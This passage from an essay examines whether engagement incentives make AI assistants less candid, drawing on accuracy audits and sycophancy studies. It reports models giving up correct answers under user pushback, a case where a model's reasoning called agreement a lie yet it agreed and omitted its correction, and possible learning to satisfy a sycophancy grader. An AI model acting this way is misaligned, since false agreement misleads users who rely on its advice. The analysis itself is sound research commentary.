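OpenAI's turn to coding and business customers most weakens link 1, which requires engagement-seeking use to grow faster or bring in more money. OpenAI gave up a viral video app and a plan for erotic chat while business revenue was becoming its largest source of income. Free ChatGPT could still attract more engagement-seeking use, but the company now earns very little from each free user.

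Link 2 now depends on which part of OpenAI makes the decision. The company as a whole has put revenue first, and a growing share of that revenue comes from work. But a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users. The team responsible for free chat could therefore keep aiming for more users, and would still have the same reason to prefer a model that brings people back.

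For link 3, OpenAI's spending on reasoning models shows revenue influencing training in a direction that should help truth-seeking use. There is no public evidence that the company has reduced the influence of user signals on its chat models. For link 4, better code is poor evidence of franker advice, because tests can catch a programmer's mistakes but not Ana's.

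## Have general assistants become less reliable?

General assistants became more accurate on neutral questions between early 2025 and late 2026. It is less clear whether they became better at sticking to a correct answer that the user doesn't want to hear.

Ana could ask, "How much of its income can a café afford to spend on rent?" Or she could write, "I'm spending half my income on rent, which is normal for a café, right?" The facts are the same, but the second message shows which answer she hopes for. An assistant can get better at answering the first kind of question while getting worse at answering the second.

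Suppose an old model answers 80 of 100 neutral questions correctly and abandons 10% of those answers when the user objects, leaving 72. A new model gets 90 right but abandons 30% of them, leaving 63. In general, if *a* is the share of answers that are right at first and *k* is the share of those that the model gives up under pressure, the share that survives is

*a*(1 − *k*).

A test that used only neutral questions would show a ten-point improvement, while people who pushed back would be nine points worse off.

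Challenges can also help, because some first answers are wrong. If the model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers when challenged, a challenge lowers accuracy only when *ak* is larger than (1 − *a*)*c*. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had enough room to finish reasoning, they corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. It recommends that tests report both rates.

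### Fewer factual errors

When OpenAI releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document that describes how it tested the model. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. Another model, which could also search, then looked for mistakes in the answers. OpenAI reported these results:

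| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (old default) | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5's fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 (old reasoning model) | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5's reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

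Later models improved further. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law, according to The Verge (2026). That August, both of ChatGPT's new models cut errors on high-stakes questions by roughly another 60%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes.

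These reductions may not be comparable, because OpenAI may have changed its prompts or its grader between measurements. Multiplying them together, which would give a fall of about four-fifths in errors on high-stakes questions between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.6, could therefore be misleading. The figures for GPT-5's reasoning model show how much results can differ between system cards. Errors made up 4.5% of claims in its own card and 1.1% in a later one, according to Aigazine, yet the share of responses with a major error was higher in the later card, at 7.3% instead of 4.8%.

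Comparisons within one card are safer, and in that later card, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 made errors in 1.5% of its claims, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The increase from GPT-5 fits the worry about crowding out, because feedback from GPT-4o's fans had shaped GPT-5.1. But the same feedback also shaped GPT-5.2, which was the most accurate of the three.

Anthropic's models seem to have improved too. According to hugobowne's third-party summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure in its system card. The measures covered inventing facts and giving in to pressure.

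### What the news audits found

Outside audits of news answers are less encouraging, though also harder to compare over time. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

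The 45% figure includes answers with sourcing problems as well as inaccurate ones. Missing or misleading sources were a serious problem in 31% of answers, and accuracy was a major problem in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The EBU and BBC saw improvements since an earlier BBC study but caution against comparing the figures directly because the new study covered many publishers.

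The best evidence of a decline appears to come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and tests chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. In its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading tools repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

Much of this increase came from chatbots answering more questions. They declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If the 2024 chatbots repeated false claims in 18 of every 100 cases but answered only 69, they failed on 26% of the questions they answered. Leaving out refusals therefore removes about half of the increase.

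The chatbots had also gained web access, which improved some answers but exposed the models to more false stories, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Neither change is good evidence of crowding out, since someone who wants to know what happened also benefits from an assistant that answers and can look things up.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported a lower rate, just over 28%. The audit covered 11 tools and only 10 false claims, so slightly harder or easier claims could shift the result considerably.

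In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR tested the six most widely used chatbots in the United States on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and challenged them more often than ordinary search results did.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Because of this scoring and the different mix of chatbots and stories, the results aren't a continuation of NewsGuard's earlier series.

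In its test, NPR's team asked about each story twice, once neutrally ("did this happen?") and once as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). The published average combines the two, so it doesn't show how much the leading questions lowered accuracy.

### Under pressure from the user

The largest documented reduction in sycophancy came with GPT-5. In OpenAI's tests on conversations that resembled real use, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. However, OpenAI had used its sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have partly learned to avoid what the grader penalized.

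Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic, then less so. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave three generations of Gemini 350 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement, and scored the answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3.0 reversed the increase. Averaged across all the instructions Keough tried, the best version of Gemini 3.0 scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43.

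Keough worked alone and used a Gemini model as the judge. Three of the five people who checked the model's scores were family members. Still, an up-and-down pattern fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophancy showed no clear trend across 54 models.

Current models are very accurate at first but often end up agreeing with a mistaken user who keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a mistaken user who responded to each answer with a new argument. They used 100 questions with a false premise and let each conversation run for up to 25 turns. A model failed if it didn't state the correct position at the start or if it later agreed with the user. The table shows how often models had failed by each point in the conversation.

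| Model | First reply | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and kept to that answer until turn 12, when it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, it had described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Where Tang and colleagues could examine the reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model agreed with the user.

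Models also fail often in conversations shorter and more ordinary than a 25-turn argument about traffic lights. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with five user messages and found that they failed between 26% and 64% of the time. Its scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these aren't rates for typical use. But 94% of the failures it identified came after the first reply, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed nearly all of them.

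These two studies show that the problem persists, but they can't show whether it has grown, because neither ran the same test on models from early 2025. Even a somewhat sycophantic assistant can be better than none. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, on tasks with a correct answer, people who consulted an ordinary chatbot made smaller errors than people who had no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also tended to move people away from their initial leanings, though a more sycophantic version did this less.

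### Free and paid models

ChatGPT has become more accurate for free users, but less so than for Plus and Pro users. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free and Go users a new default model, apparently GPT-5.6 Luna, and gave Plus and Pro users GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares both with GPT-5.5 Instant. The last two rows are scores on OpenAI's health tests, adjusted for answer length.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna | Sol |
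|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on high-stakes questions | baseline | over 60% lower | about 60% lower |
| Errors on fact-heavy and user-flagged questions | baseline | about 30% lower | about 60% lower |
| General health questions (out of 100) | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| Questions for clinicians (out of 100) | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Luna was better than the old default on every measure, so Sol's improvements didn't make the assistant less reliable for free users. The gap between Luna and Sol was small on general health questions and much larger on professional ones.

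Paying for a stronger model is less useful for avoiding flattery. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.040 for sycophancy, only a little better than the fast model's 0.052. In Keough's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models sometimes drifted further toward the user's view over several turns.

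### Tests and rules before launch

After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy before launch. In such a test, staff send the model a fixed set of messages likely to elicit flattery, score the replies and compare the scores with the current model's. If the new model does worse, they can hold it back even if users liked it in an A/B test.

This could have stopped the April update, but a fixed test can go out of date. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran an older set of sycophancy questions on three recent models and got scores at or near zero, though with very few trials. The models still showed sycophancy on a different test about personal advice.

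*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows that a model can pass one test of whether it defers to users and fail a very similar one. Parikh asked 106 models about choices such as what to name a cat. When a user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", newer models often agreed less than when asked a neutral question. But when the user said they had already settled on Luna and then asked the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models agreed more, by 24 points on average.

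For GPT-5.6 Luna, agreement fell by 28 points when the user added "right?" and rose by 48 points when the user had already decided. A company that tested only the first wording would think it had solved the problem. Parikh's questions had no correct answers, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Published rules can help if a company trains its models to follow them. A written rule didn't prevent the April 2025 update. OpenAI says it used a large and varied set of examples to teach GPT-6 Astra to apply its rules. A rule against optimizing for engagement acts earlier in the process by keeping the time users spend out of the reward signal and launch decisions, but outsiders can't check whether a company follows it.

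Training against sycophancy is the most likely reason for GPT-5's improvement, because it targeted the problem directly. But GPT-5 also differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so the before-and-after comparison can't prove that this training caused the improvement.

### Who benefits from a personality setting?

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the effect of standing instructions, though not ChatGPT's preset personalities. In one set of instructions, they told the model to put accuracy first. In another, they asked for accuracy along with warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. The last column shows how often the model ignored, distorted or overrode the user's feelings or choices.

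| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | at most 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

The results show that a company can greatly reduce flattery with instructions, without making its assistant cold. The results may be weaker elsewhere, because the researchers wrote the combined instructions with their own scoring rules in mind.

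A candid setting would protect Ana if it changed what the assistant told her about the rent, and if she knew to turn it on. A setting that only made the tone drier might make things worse, because she could mistake bluntness for honesty.

An encouraging setting could let Ben opt out of candor. That is fine while he wants a pep talk, but the setting may still be on the next day when he asks about his accounts. A better design would keep every personality candid about important facts and let the setting control only how warmly the assistant delivers them. Ben could still ask for a pep talk when he wanted one.

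### What a better model can hide

A steady rise in accuracy could still hide a cost of training on users' reactions, as these invented figures show.

| Model | Correct on neutral questions | Correct when the user hopes for another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 85% | 70% |
| This year's model, trained with user signals | 93% | 78% |
| This year's model, trained without them | 93% | 88% |

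Comparing this year's released model with last year's would show an eight-point gain on both kinds of question. Only the last row shows that training on user signals lowered the score by ten points when people hoped for a particular answer. The company could measure that drop by training the same model with and without user signals, asking both versions the same questions in neutral and hopeful forms, and then pushing back on their answers.

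The comparison could also favor user signals. Users' reactions can reward flattery, but they can also help a company find mistakes. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors.

Outsiders can already do a limited version of this with open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training, as Parikh did with OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the model that the user had already decided raised its agreement by 19 points before the stage that trained it on preferences between answers, and by 42 points after it. Those preferences didn't come from ChatGPT's users, so the result is weak evidence about OpenAI's training. But OpenAI could run the same test on its own models before and after it adds user signals.
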